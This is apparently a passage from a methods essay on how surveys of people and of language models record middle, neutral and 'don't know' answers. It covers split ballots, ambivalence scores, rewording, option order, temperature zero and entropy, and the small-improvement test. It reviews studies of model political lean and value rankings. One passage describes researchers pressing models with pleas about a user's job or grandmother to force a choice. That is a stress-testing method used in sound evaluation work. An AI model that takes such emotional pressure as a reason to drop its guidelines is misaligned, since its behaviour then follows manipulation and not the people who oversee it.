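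Middle options raise the same problem less obviously. More people give a middle answer when a question offers one, and the balance between the two sides usually changes little. This could happen because neutral people no longer have to pick a side or because people with a lean take the chance to hide it, and split ballots can't separate the two explanations.

The wording of the option also matters. "Keep the law as it is" is a position on the law, whereas "neither agree nor disagree" is true both of someone with a balanced view and of someone who has never thought about the subject. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people which of these they meant.

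Interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain, face to face in 2008, one of three questions: how well the European Commission was performing, how important British nanotechnology was, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. The printed cards showed five options with "neither" in the middle and no "don't know", though interviewers accepted "don't know" from anyone who volunteered it. They then asked everyone who chose "neither" whether they didn't really have an opinion, had an opinion that was right in the middle, or meant something else, which they explained in their own words.

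The vast majority of people who chose the middle option had no opinion, and only a small share were truly neutral. Sturgis and colleagues call the no-opinion answers face-saving don't knows. Moving them out of the middle category significantly changed the distribution of opinion and its relationship to other variables. They were most common among people who said they were interested in the subject. Satisficing doesn't easily explain this, because people who don't care should be the most likely to avoid effort. Someone who claims an interest in science has more reason to avoid admitting they have no view on nanotechnology.

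The researchers deliberately chose obscure subjects, and only 41% to 58% of respondents took a side. On abortion or immigration, far more of the people who choose the middle option might actually hold a middle view. The follow-up also had no ready-made answer for people who leaned slightly one way, and saying "I don't really have an opinion" is an easy way to end the conversation.

Other evidence, though, suggests that people who choose the midpoint more often lack an opinion than hide one. Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Neil Malhotra and others that asked such people which way they leaned. The measure became less valid when those who named a side were counted as mild supporters or opponents. Language models may differ, because a developer can train a model to withhold its views.

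### Rating each side separately

Some people who avoid taking a side do have opinions. In the 1956 Michigan survey, respondents who passed the filter could still answer "not sure, it depends". In Smith's review, which averages the results over fifteen questions, about 60% of the answers that took no side were "no opinion" and 34% were "it depends". In 1960 the figures were 53% and 41%. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't know" answers came from people who were torn.

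In *Educated Don't Knows*, Smith found that respondents without a high-school education were 3.6 times as likely as the college-educated to say they had no opinion, but somewhat less likely to say "it depends". He allows that this could partly be a difference in style, since educated people may prefer to describe their indecision as complicated. The difference is still a good reason not to count both answers as the same kind of neutrality.

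A single scale from "oppose" to "favour" can't record being torn, because it assumes that every reason on one side cancels a reason on the other. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan suggested splitting the scale in two. Respondents first rate what is good about a proposal while ignoring anything bad, and then rate what is bad while ignoring anything good. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, a measure that Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published in 1995 scores ambivalence as

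(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The first part is the average of the two ratings, and the second is a penalty for one-sidedness. For the petrol tax, each rating runs from 0 to 4. Someone who thinks the tax would greatly help the climate and greatly harm poor drivers gives it 4 and 4, and scores 4. Someone who sees little to say for or against it gives it 0 and 0, and scores 0. Both would probably mark the middle of an ordinary scale. A committed supporter with ratings of 4 and 0 scores −2.

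Low ratings on both sides could mean that a respondent is indifferent to the tax or has never heard of it. The interval method that Ellerby and colleagues developed can help distinguish the two. Respondents draw an ellipse on the scale instead of marking a point. A small ellipse at the centre indicates a neutral position, and one that covers the whole scale indicates "don't know". In their validation study, people drew wider ellipses when a question was vague, when they had less information, and when the right answer was a range. A wide ellipse could also come from ambivalence, so the two methods work better together than either alone.

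### Trying the same tests on a model

How often people choose the middle option is a poor guide to how often models will. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement*, had three models predict the answers of 340 Americans from their profiles. Of the real respondents, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. Some shortfall is natural, since an answer that a quarter of people give will seldom be the best guess for any one person. But on a three-point question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini predicted the middle option for 86% of people. Although the models were predicting other people's answers rather than giving their own, an evaluator who tested only one of these questions could misjudge how readily a model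 picks the midpoint.

Invented laws should be more informative, because the evaluator doesn't need to know what a model's opinion is. The Public Affairs Act itself would be a bad choice, since accounts of the experiment have been in print for decades and a model may have learned that the act is invented. New names are easy to make up, and the evaluator can vary how much they suggest. One name could give no hint of the law's content, another could sound like a tax cut, and a third like a welfare programme. The evaluator should ask about each law with and without an invitation to say "I don't know of this law".

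If a model takes sides based on the name, it is doing what the Monetary Control Act's supporters did, and its steady answers about real but obscure bills may have the same source. If it splits evenly on the uninformative name, its average answer is balanced even though it can't have a balanced view of the subject. If it takes a side only when the invitation is missing, the evaluator has an estimate of *g* for that model and format. As with people, though, a familiar subject will probably draw more answers than an invented one.

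An evaluator can ask a model whether "neither" meant no opinion or a balanced one, but follow-up questions like this need more care. The model writes its explanation afterwards, with its earlier answer in its context, and the explanation may not describe what produced that answer. People also misreport their reasons, but a model's explanation is easy to check. If the model's explanation is that its view is balanced, it should give similar ratings to the case for and the case against when asked for each in a separate conversation, and the ratings should stay similar when the wording changes.

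## Repeating and rewording the question to a model

An evaluator can easily ask a model the same question in ten different wordings, but many early studies of political bias used only one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, the same 62 statements that Debevc and colleagues later used. Ten of the twelve pushed the model to pick one of the test's four answers, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no middle option. Only three checked whether the results held when the wording or order changed, and none of the checks was conclusive.

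### Forcing and rewording the Political Compass Test

Röttger and colleagues ran experiments on up to ten models, all now obsolete, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4. They first listed the four answers without telling the model to choose one. Four models never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to give one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model can't hold opinions, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and 22 contained arguments for only one side. An answer counted as an abstention can therefore still favour one side.

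The researchers then pressed the models harder, first with plain instructions to choose, then with pleas that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally with pleas that the user's grandmother would otherwise die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the pleas were added. One version of Mistral 7B complied every time. A score based on forced answers therefore depends on the wording used to force them as well as on the model.

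Röttger and colleagues tested two compliant models by changing only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion on" to "What is your view on". Across ten such versions, Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording moved each model's overall position further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, though the test placed the two men less than three points apart on axes 20 points long.

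In the last experiment, the models were asked to write free text, such as a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so these models probably tended to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in free text, or both.

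However, GPT-3.5 gave no contradictory answers on 39 of the statements, and Mistral 7B gave none on 48. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make claims about a model's answers in particular settings, not about its politics in general.

### Reversed lists and cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined studies that use surveys to find out which country's culture a model resembles. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Every model changed some of its answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions (0.114). Reversing the options could therefore make a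 model resemble a different country.

The same models also judged pairs of cover letters written in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Khan and colleagues varied whether the model rated the letters together or separately, how many points the scale had, which role the model played, and whether it gave reasons before its rating. They tested each change on six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. These differences are weaker evidence of instability than those from the reversed lists, because some of the changes are substantive. A hiring manager and a job applicant, for example, might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

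Mantas Mazeika and others reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between two options. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries three times in each direction. When the scale included "No preference", GPT-4o picked it in all of the roughly 330 comparisons. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared.

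The answers were all "No preference", so the neutral average can't be the result of opposing answers cancelling out. Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the format. But they asked about each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first country would have cancelled out. The ranking could have come from either a slight lean or some other rule for breaking ties.

### What temperature zero hides

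Except in the country comparisons, Khan and colleagues ran every question three times at temperature zero and averaged the results. These repeats add almost nothing, because at temperature zero a model gives the same answer each time, apart from occasional small numerical differences in the computation. The survey experiment therefore suppressed random sampling and measured systematic effects of format, despite the word "randomness" in the paper's title.

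Röttger and colleagues also used temperature zero, so with a single wording GPT-3.5 would have looked stable on all 62 statements. Its contradictions appeared only when they reworded the question.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Its answer would reverse at temperature zero, even though the two sets of answers would be almost indistinguishable at temperature one. An evaluator sampling at temperature one would need about 5,000 answers per wording before the difference reached two standard errors. Some of GPT-3.5's 23 contradictions may be near-ties of this kind and others large swings, but the number of contradictions doesn't show how many are of each kind.

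Evaluators can avoid both problems by reading the token probabilities directly. If the developer doesn't release them, evaluators can instead sample many answers to each of several wordings at a temperature above zero.

### Separating noise from the effect of the prompt

Once an evaluator has many answers to each version of a question, a standard identity from information theory shows how much of the variation comes from the version. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

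H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two answers has 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47.

Let Y be the answer and Q the version of the prompt, meaning its wording and the order of its options. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | Q) + I(Y; Q).

H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. H(Y | Q) is the average entropy of the answers within a single version of the question, which comes from random sampling. I(Y; Q), the mutual information, is how much knowing the version reduces uncertainty about the answer.

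Three of the models in the petrol-tax example looked neutral on average because their answers cancelled out. If the evaluator removes the "neither" option, so that each model has to agree or disagree, the identity separates the random model from the other two.

| Model | Total | Within a version | Between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| C: first option | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit, from order |
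| D: follows wording | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit, from wording |

Model B's entropy rises to 1.58 bits when "neither" is restored, because it then picks among three options. Model A, which always answers "neither", has zero entropy in every column, and so does a model that always supports the tax. The method can therefore rule out noise and format as the source of a neutral result, but it cannot show why a model consistently answers "neither".

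The evaluator should compare the answers for every combination of wording and order. For example, a model might agree with the original wording when "agree" comes first, agree with the paraphrase when "disagree" comes first, and disagree otherwise. Comparing only the two wordings or only the two orders would show no difference, even though wording and order together determine every answer.

Small samples also exaggerate the variation between versions. With one answer per version, all the variation appears to lie between versions, even if the model answers at random. With 100 answers spread over four versions, a model choosing at random between two options will show about 0.02 bits of variation between versions on average, although the true figure is zero. Shuffling the version labels many times and recalculating the figure each time shows how much variation to expect by chance.

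For *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) put each of 107 contested questions from Britannica's ProCon website into six neutrally worded templates and ran every template 15 times. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers favoured the same side. Total entropy in those cases is at most about 0.3 bits, so neither sampling nor the choice of template can have affected the answers much.

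Claude 3.5 Haiku's even split on whether historic statues should be taken down is harder to interpret. Its answers may have varied within all six templates, which would fit either noise or indifference. The same overall split would also result if three templates consistently produced yes and three consistently produced no, which would be an effect of wording.

### Habits that look like centrism

Some response styles persist when questions are reworded and still produce answers that average out to the political centre. For example, Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss national referendum proposals and told them to answer only yes or no. In German, Grok 4.20 answered yes to three of the 48 and Mistral Large to eight.

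Whether a proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference to how often the models voted no. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. A no vote counts as conservative on a progressive proposal and as progressive on a conservative one. If both kinds of proposal have equal weight, Grok took the progressive side 51% of the time and Mistral 55%, so an auditor who looked only at those two figures would call both models balanced.

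Barmettler attributes the votes to an aversion to change. But a yes in these referendums is normally a vote for change, so a preference for the status quo and a habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes. Asking whether to keep the present law would distinguish the two.

Mistral's answers in other languages suggest that it had no settled opposition to change. It voted yes on 17% of proposals in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on only about 28 answers. If every refusal were counted as a no, the Romansh rate would still be about 48%. Grok's yes rate was 17% or lower in all four languages.

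A model can also look consistent because it habitually gives the same answer. Grok and Qwen 3.5 Plus each gave the same answer in every language on 83% of the votes. Grok voted no so often that its answers would have matched on about 61% of votes even if they had been unrelated across languages. Qwen voted yes about half the time, so unrelated answers would have matched on only about 12%. Qwen's 83% is therefore much better evidence than Grok's that the content of the proposal determined the answer.

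Triedman and Shmatikov found the opposite tendency. All five models that answered the full set of issues gave more "pro" than "con" answers on most of them. The share ranged from 57.7% of issues for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. With about 100 issues, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Gemini's figure could be due to chance, but Llama's could not.

An even split may also be the wrong baseline. "Pro" means whichever side ProCon worded as the positive one, and those sides may have better arguments or more supporters. For instance, every model always agreed that AI benefits society, which could reflect a habit of agreeing, a real leaning or both.

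The response tendencies found so far differ in direction, so no single correction will fit every model and questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a shift towards "no", MILLSTONE found a pull towards "pro", and Röttger and colleagues found that answers changed from agreement to disagreement between formats.

Corrections from research on people may not work for models either. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as a leading phrase, a reversed list or an added "don't know" option. Others differed only in misspellings or scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases tested, and every model's answers shifted significantly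 with at least some of the changes that people generally ignore.

Those misspelled questions are worth copying as a control. If a few typos change a model's answers as much as reversing the list does, the reversal's effect may have little to do with order.

Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether models, like people, are easier to sway when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty as entropy divided by its maximum, log₂ n for n options, and found no consistent link with the size of the biases. One possible reason is that a model can have low entropy and still be easy to sway. Model C's entropy is zero within any one version of the question, even though its answers depend entirely on option order.

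### Reversing the question

The remedy for a yes or no habit is to ask each question in both directions and report two numbers. Let a be the model's average agreement with a statement, from −1 to +1, and b its average agreement with the opposite statement. Then

lean = (a − b)/2 and style = (a + b)/2.

| Respondent | a | b | Lean | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
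| Supports the tax | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Grok on Swiss votes | −0.83 | −0.88 | +0.03 | −0.85 |
| Mistral on Swiss votes | −0.57 | −0.76 | +0.10 | −0.66 |

In the two Swiss rows, a comes from the progressive proposals and b from the conservative ones. The proposals were not exact opposites, so these rows are approximate. Grok's lean is almost the same as a neutral model's, but its style score is different.

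The same arithmetic works for option order. For a two-option question, a becomes the average answer when "agree" comes first, and b becomes the average when "disagree" comes first, after reversing its sign. With three options, the evaluator can use all six orders, so that "neither" is not always in the middle. Random shuffling is fine as long as the evaluator records the order each time.

It is not always easy to write the exact opposite of a statement. Someone who thinks the petrol tax is about right will disagree both that it should rise and that it should fall, and those answers reflect a consistent view rather than a habit of saying no. "Should rise" and "should not rise" are better opposites, although the negation may also cause mistakes.

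Rewording also fails if every version has the same slant. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of prompts on six political topics. One set was made by inserting fixed phrases into templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other to resemble real users' requests. On a scale from −2 to +2, judges placed GPT-5.4 mini's replies to the prompts meant to be neutral an average of 0.48 points from neutral for the templates and 0.07 for Claude's prompts. The templates produced the larger lean in 14 of 18 settings.

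Chalkidis attributes much of the gap to the inserted phrases. One neutral template referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and human readers took similar phrases as criticism. Fifty templates built around such a phrase could produce consistent results that share its slant. The comparison does not show which set comes closer to the model's real lean, because nobody knows what that is, and natural-sounding prompts may simply draw more hedged replies. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the two sets on neutral prompts, and the choice of prompts mattered much less on other topics.

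### Stability in 2026

Recent models are steadier than the ones Röttger and colleagues tested, but some are much steadier than others. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, truth and the source of morality, repeating each question ten times with the options reshuffled each time. On average, two answers to the same question differed 13% of the time when they came from the same model and 22% of the time when they came from different models. The rate within a single model was 5% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

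For comparison, Jenke and King's human respondents changed 23% of their answers, though the questions were very different. The 22% between models includes each model's own inconsistency, so real differences between the models add only about nine points. Someone who ran DeepSeek once and another model once could easily mistake noise for a disagreement. The 13% also combines random sampling with the effect of option order, because the order changed on every call. Calculating the entropy within each order would separate the two.

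Lopez-Sola and colleagues also paraphrased a second questionnaire, 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' scores on those four scales correlated at 0.99 between the original and paraphrased wordings. That is partly because models scored some scales higher than others under either wording. The average difference between wordings is more informative. It was 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.73 to 1.15 among people. But each score averages at least five statements, so changes on individual statements could have cancelled out.

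Consistency varied more in Barmettler's results. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of proposals and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on only 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Memorization may have made the top models more consistent, since most of the vote results were public before the test and GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time. An evaluator in 2026 can't assume that models in general are either stable or unstable.

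### Repeatable answers that do not predict conduct

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested repeatability on a larger scale. Contreras gave 25 models 300 items about their own habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked each item 30 times in fresh conversations at temperature one. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. Most items asked how much the model agreed with a statement, and about half of those were reverse-worded. In the final questionnaire, the gap between forward and reversed items on the same trait was at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

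By the usual standards of questionnaire design, this is an excellent result. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it as much less guarded.

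Unreliable ratings explain only part of the gap. Noise in the human ratings capped the correlations the study could have found at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Wordiness came closest, at 0.40. With only 25 models, the estimate for each trait is imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out even moderate agreement overall.

Asking a question thirty times in the same wording averages out sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the effects of the wording or format. When Contreras replaced the agree–disagree statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the first. A model's answers to one kind of question can therefore be highly repeatable without predicting what it does elsewhere.

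These items concerned conversational habits, but the Swiss study found a similar gap in political opinions. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on a 67-question policy questionnaire, but on the referendums most of them agreed more with centrist and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties its votes would favour, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Part of the change may come from the format, because the questionnaire had four options and the referendum prompts allowed only yes or no.

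If a model scores at the midpoint every time it answers a questionnaire, the evaluator has good evidence that random noise did not cause the score. To find out whether the model treats the two sides of the petrol-tax debate alike, the evaluator could ask it to write a speech for each side and have people compare the speeches.

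## Letting models answer "equal" or "it depends"

Repeating and rewording a question can't show why a model keeps answering "neither". *Mind the Gap* instead asks models about their priorities in the abstract, then has them choose in concrete dilemmas, and tests whether the neutral answers help predict the choices.

Pranav Mahajan and three co-authors ran this comparison on 24 models. They took 3,000 dilemmas and a list of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The list draws on the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

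### Two rankings of the same values

The abstract questions name two values and ask which should generally take priority when they conflict. Pairing each of the 16 values with every other, in both orders and five wordings, makes 1,200 questions. The model's stated ranking orders the values by the share of comparisons each one wins.

In the dilemmas, the model chooses between two actions. For example, an AI system might have to report a lie or let it stand to save a life. Another language model labelled the values behind each action beforehand, such as truthfulness for reporting the lie and care for staying silent. When the model picks an action, that action's values count as beating the other action's values. The Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players, turns these wins and losses into the revealed ranking.

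Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the two rankings agree. If d is the gap between a value's places in the two rankings, then for 16 values

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 680.

ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. At a ρ of 0.2, a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by almost six places, and at 0.7 by between three and four. Two unrelated rankings would produce a ρ between about −0.5 and 0.5 roughly 95% of the time, so a ρ of 0.2 for a single model is hardly evidence of agreement.

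Both sets of questions came in a forced format and an expanded format that added "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings because keeping them would have produced too many ties.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Clearly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
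| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the expanded abstract answers were neutral, so the middle row is based on at most about half of the answers.

### Why dropping answers helped

Mahajan and colleagues think the neutral answers reflected weak preferences. Suppose a model strongly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has only a slight preference between privacy and justice. If it has to choose, the order of the options may decide the second comparison, and that result counts as much in the ranking as the first. Letting the model answer "equal" keeps this order effect out of the ranking.

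Dropping neutral answers only helps if the model says "equal" or "depends" more often about close pairs than about clear ones. If neutral answers fell on pairs at random, dropping them would leave a rougher ranking, and agreement with the dilemmas would tend to fall. The rise in agreement is therefore good evidence that neutral answers carry information. The pattern across 16 models with a score on a general capability index fits this explanation, since the more capable ones tended to show higher agreement when neutral answers were allowed (a correlation of 0.58) but not when every choice was forced (−0.2).

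But a change of wording could explain part of the rise. The forced baseline follows the original protocol, which includes questions about which value is "more important to uphold". The expanded questions are about two values in conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma. A cleaner test would take a model's forced answers, remove the pairs that got a neutral answer in the expanded format, and recalculate the correlation. The control would be to remove the same number of pairs at random.

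Another result casts doubt on the idea that a model's stated ranking guides its choices. When the researchers put each model's own ranking into its standing instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas, agreement between the ranking and the choices often went down, and it did so consistently for Anthropic's Claude models. Sixteen priorities may be too many to apply at once. In earlier work that the researchers cite, similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

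### Why the agreement then disappeared

The fall in the last row could mean that models have few firm preferences about concrete cases, and *Mind the Gap* leans towards that reading. But there may also have been too few non-neutral answers left to rank the values reliably. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. If 95% of the answers are neutral, only seven or eight remain for each value, and a win rate based on eight answers has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. The study excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit could have chosen a side in only about 30 of 3,000 dilemmas.

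Comparing models can test this explanation. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still chose one of the actions in most dilemmas, while versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers in nearly all of them. If agreement fell because models chose an action too rarely, the Llama models should have kept most of theirs. An evaluator could also discard forced choices at random until equally few remain, and see how far the correlation drops.

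A habit of answering "depends" would produce the same fall. In the printed prompts, "equal" was always third and "depends" always last, so a preference for the last position would look like indecision. In the dilemmas, the model also had to give its letter before any reasoning. Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time, which is doubtful as a measure of its views because exact equality should be rare. Mixing in dilemmas with an obvious answer would show whether a model chooses "equal" or "depends" out of habit.

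Models often make a decision even when they are allowed to avoid it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had models decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option, and people expressed indecision more often. These results may differ from those in *Mind the Gap* because a coin flip still commits the respondent to a way of allocating the kidney, while "depends" commits it to nothing. The two studies also used different models, so the wording of the option may not fully explain the difference.

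A neutral option does not necessarily remove a lean from the remaining answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found that when models could also answer neutrally in social-bias tests, their definite answers leaned in much the same way as forced ones.

*Mind the Gap* used deterministic decoding, at temperature zero, for all its answers. The researchers take the stability of the resulting rankings as a sign that they reflect real propensities. But they could not measure variation between repeated answers at that setting, so even a neutrality rate of 100% could come largely from near-ties.

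### The small-improvement test

The small-improvement test for indifference comes from the philosophy of value. In an example from Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original careers were not equal.

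The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small improvement argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B too.

An evaluator can run the same test on a model's answers about the petrol tax:

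- **A:** raise the tax by 5p a litre and spend the money on rural buses.
- **A+:** do the same, while a donor gives the buses another £1 million.
- **B:** leave the tax alone.
- **B+:** leave the tax alone, while the donor gives £1 million to road repairs.

If the model can also answer "equal" or "depends", the possible explanations for a neutral first answer predict different results.

| Explanation | A or B? | A+ or A? | A+ or B? | A or B+? |
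|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "equal" | A+ | A+ | B+ |
| Incomparability | "depends" | A+ | "depends" | "depends" |
| Random choice | scattered | scattered | scattered | scattered |
| Habit of saying "depends" | "depends" | "depends" | "depends" | "depends" |

The comparison between A+ and A is the control. A model that can't choose even between these two either ignores the content or doesn't treat the donation as an improvement. Adding the donation to each side in turn matters because a model with an unstated lean towards the tax would also pick A+ over B, but it might still pick A when the donation is added to B.

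The test also works with forced choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's Opus models split nearly evenly on eight matters of taste, such as café names, and notes that this could be indifference or a habit of picking the option in a particular position. A small improvement to one option should break the tie if the model is indifferent, but not if it is choosing by position.

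With noisy answers, the evaluator has to compare rates. An indifferent model should pick A+ over B about as often as it picks A+ over A, since it values A and B equally. If it picks A+ 80 times in 100 against A but only 50 times in 100 against B, that suggests incomparability. The model may also have missed the donation, which is easier to overlook beside a different policy than when the rest of the text is identical. Raising the donation in steps would help. An indifferent model should start to favour A+ straight away, a model that finds the options incomparable should favour it only once the sum is large, and a model answering at random should never favour it.

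Philosophers disagree about what the original argument proves. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza, 2008) objects that the argument doesn't separate incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and adding one hair to a borderline man doesn't settle whether he is bald. Others hold that one career really is better and we don't know which. Chang thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A respondent could hesitate between A+ and B on any of these views, so a model's answers can't show which is right. This matters little for an audit of political lean, because none of the views implies that the respondent favours a side.

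### Whether models recognise incomparability

A model could find two options incomparable and still fail to report it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) studied a related ability by asking models about other people's preferences, where the evaluator knows whether an answer exists. For example, if someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and salad, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have pizza and salad or sushi and burgers.

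GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b said at most 20% of the time that such a question had no answer. In at least 80% of cases they picked the bundle containing the top-ranked item, even when the other bundle held 20 items. Nearly all of them applied this rule without mentioning it. Lowering the temperature to zero on the two models that allow it changed nothing, so random sampling wasn't the cause.

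A rule like this could make a model look as if it had a firm preference. If the model answers questions about its own priorities the same way and is forced to choose between two incomparable policies, it might always pick the one that scores higher on a single consideration.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models 150 statements of the form "this person prefers X to Y", covering 100 items. For some pairs, a chain of nine statements settled which item the person preferred, while for others no chain existed. The models answered either freely or from a list that included "not enough information to decide". These are the shares of correct answers:

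| Model | No chain, free answer | No chain, with option | Chain, free answer | Chain, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

When the option was listed, all four models looked perfect on the pairs that have no answer, but only Gemini used the option selectively. Claude got every answerable pair right when it answered freely, but only a third when the option was listed. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b found every chain of three but often missed long chains in either format.

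These are logic problems about someone else's tastes, so the percentages don't carry over to political questions. But Claude's result makes the habit explanation for *Mind the Gap* more plausible, because Claude stopped giving some answers it could otherwise give when it was offered a way to avoid choosing. A neutrality rate therefore means little without results from a matching set of questions that have clear answers.

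### Neutrality that changes with the task

If a model's neutrality is a stable trait, it should persist when the model reaches its answer in a different way. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs), which covers 20 topics and offers "neutral" and "refused" as separate answers. They put each question to ten models five times, asking them to give only an answer, to reason first, or to reconsider an earlier answer.

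GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o refused most often when they had to answer at once, and much less often when they reasoned first. The survey's non-neutrality score runs from 0, for a model that is always neutral or refuses, to 1, for one that always picks an extreme answer. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.64 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.79 to 0.69. Since refusals count as zero, GPT-4o's score could rise because it refused less, even if its opinions stayed the same.

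Refusals can also hide a one-sided set of answers. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo took a position only 9% of the time, but it was always the most strongly pro-choice one available. Counting refusals as zero gives an average of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, which looks close to neutral. But that 9% is only about nine replies, and nearly all of them could have come from asking two questions repeatedly.

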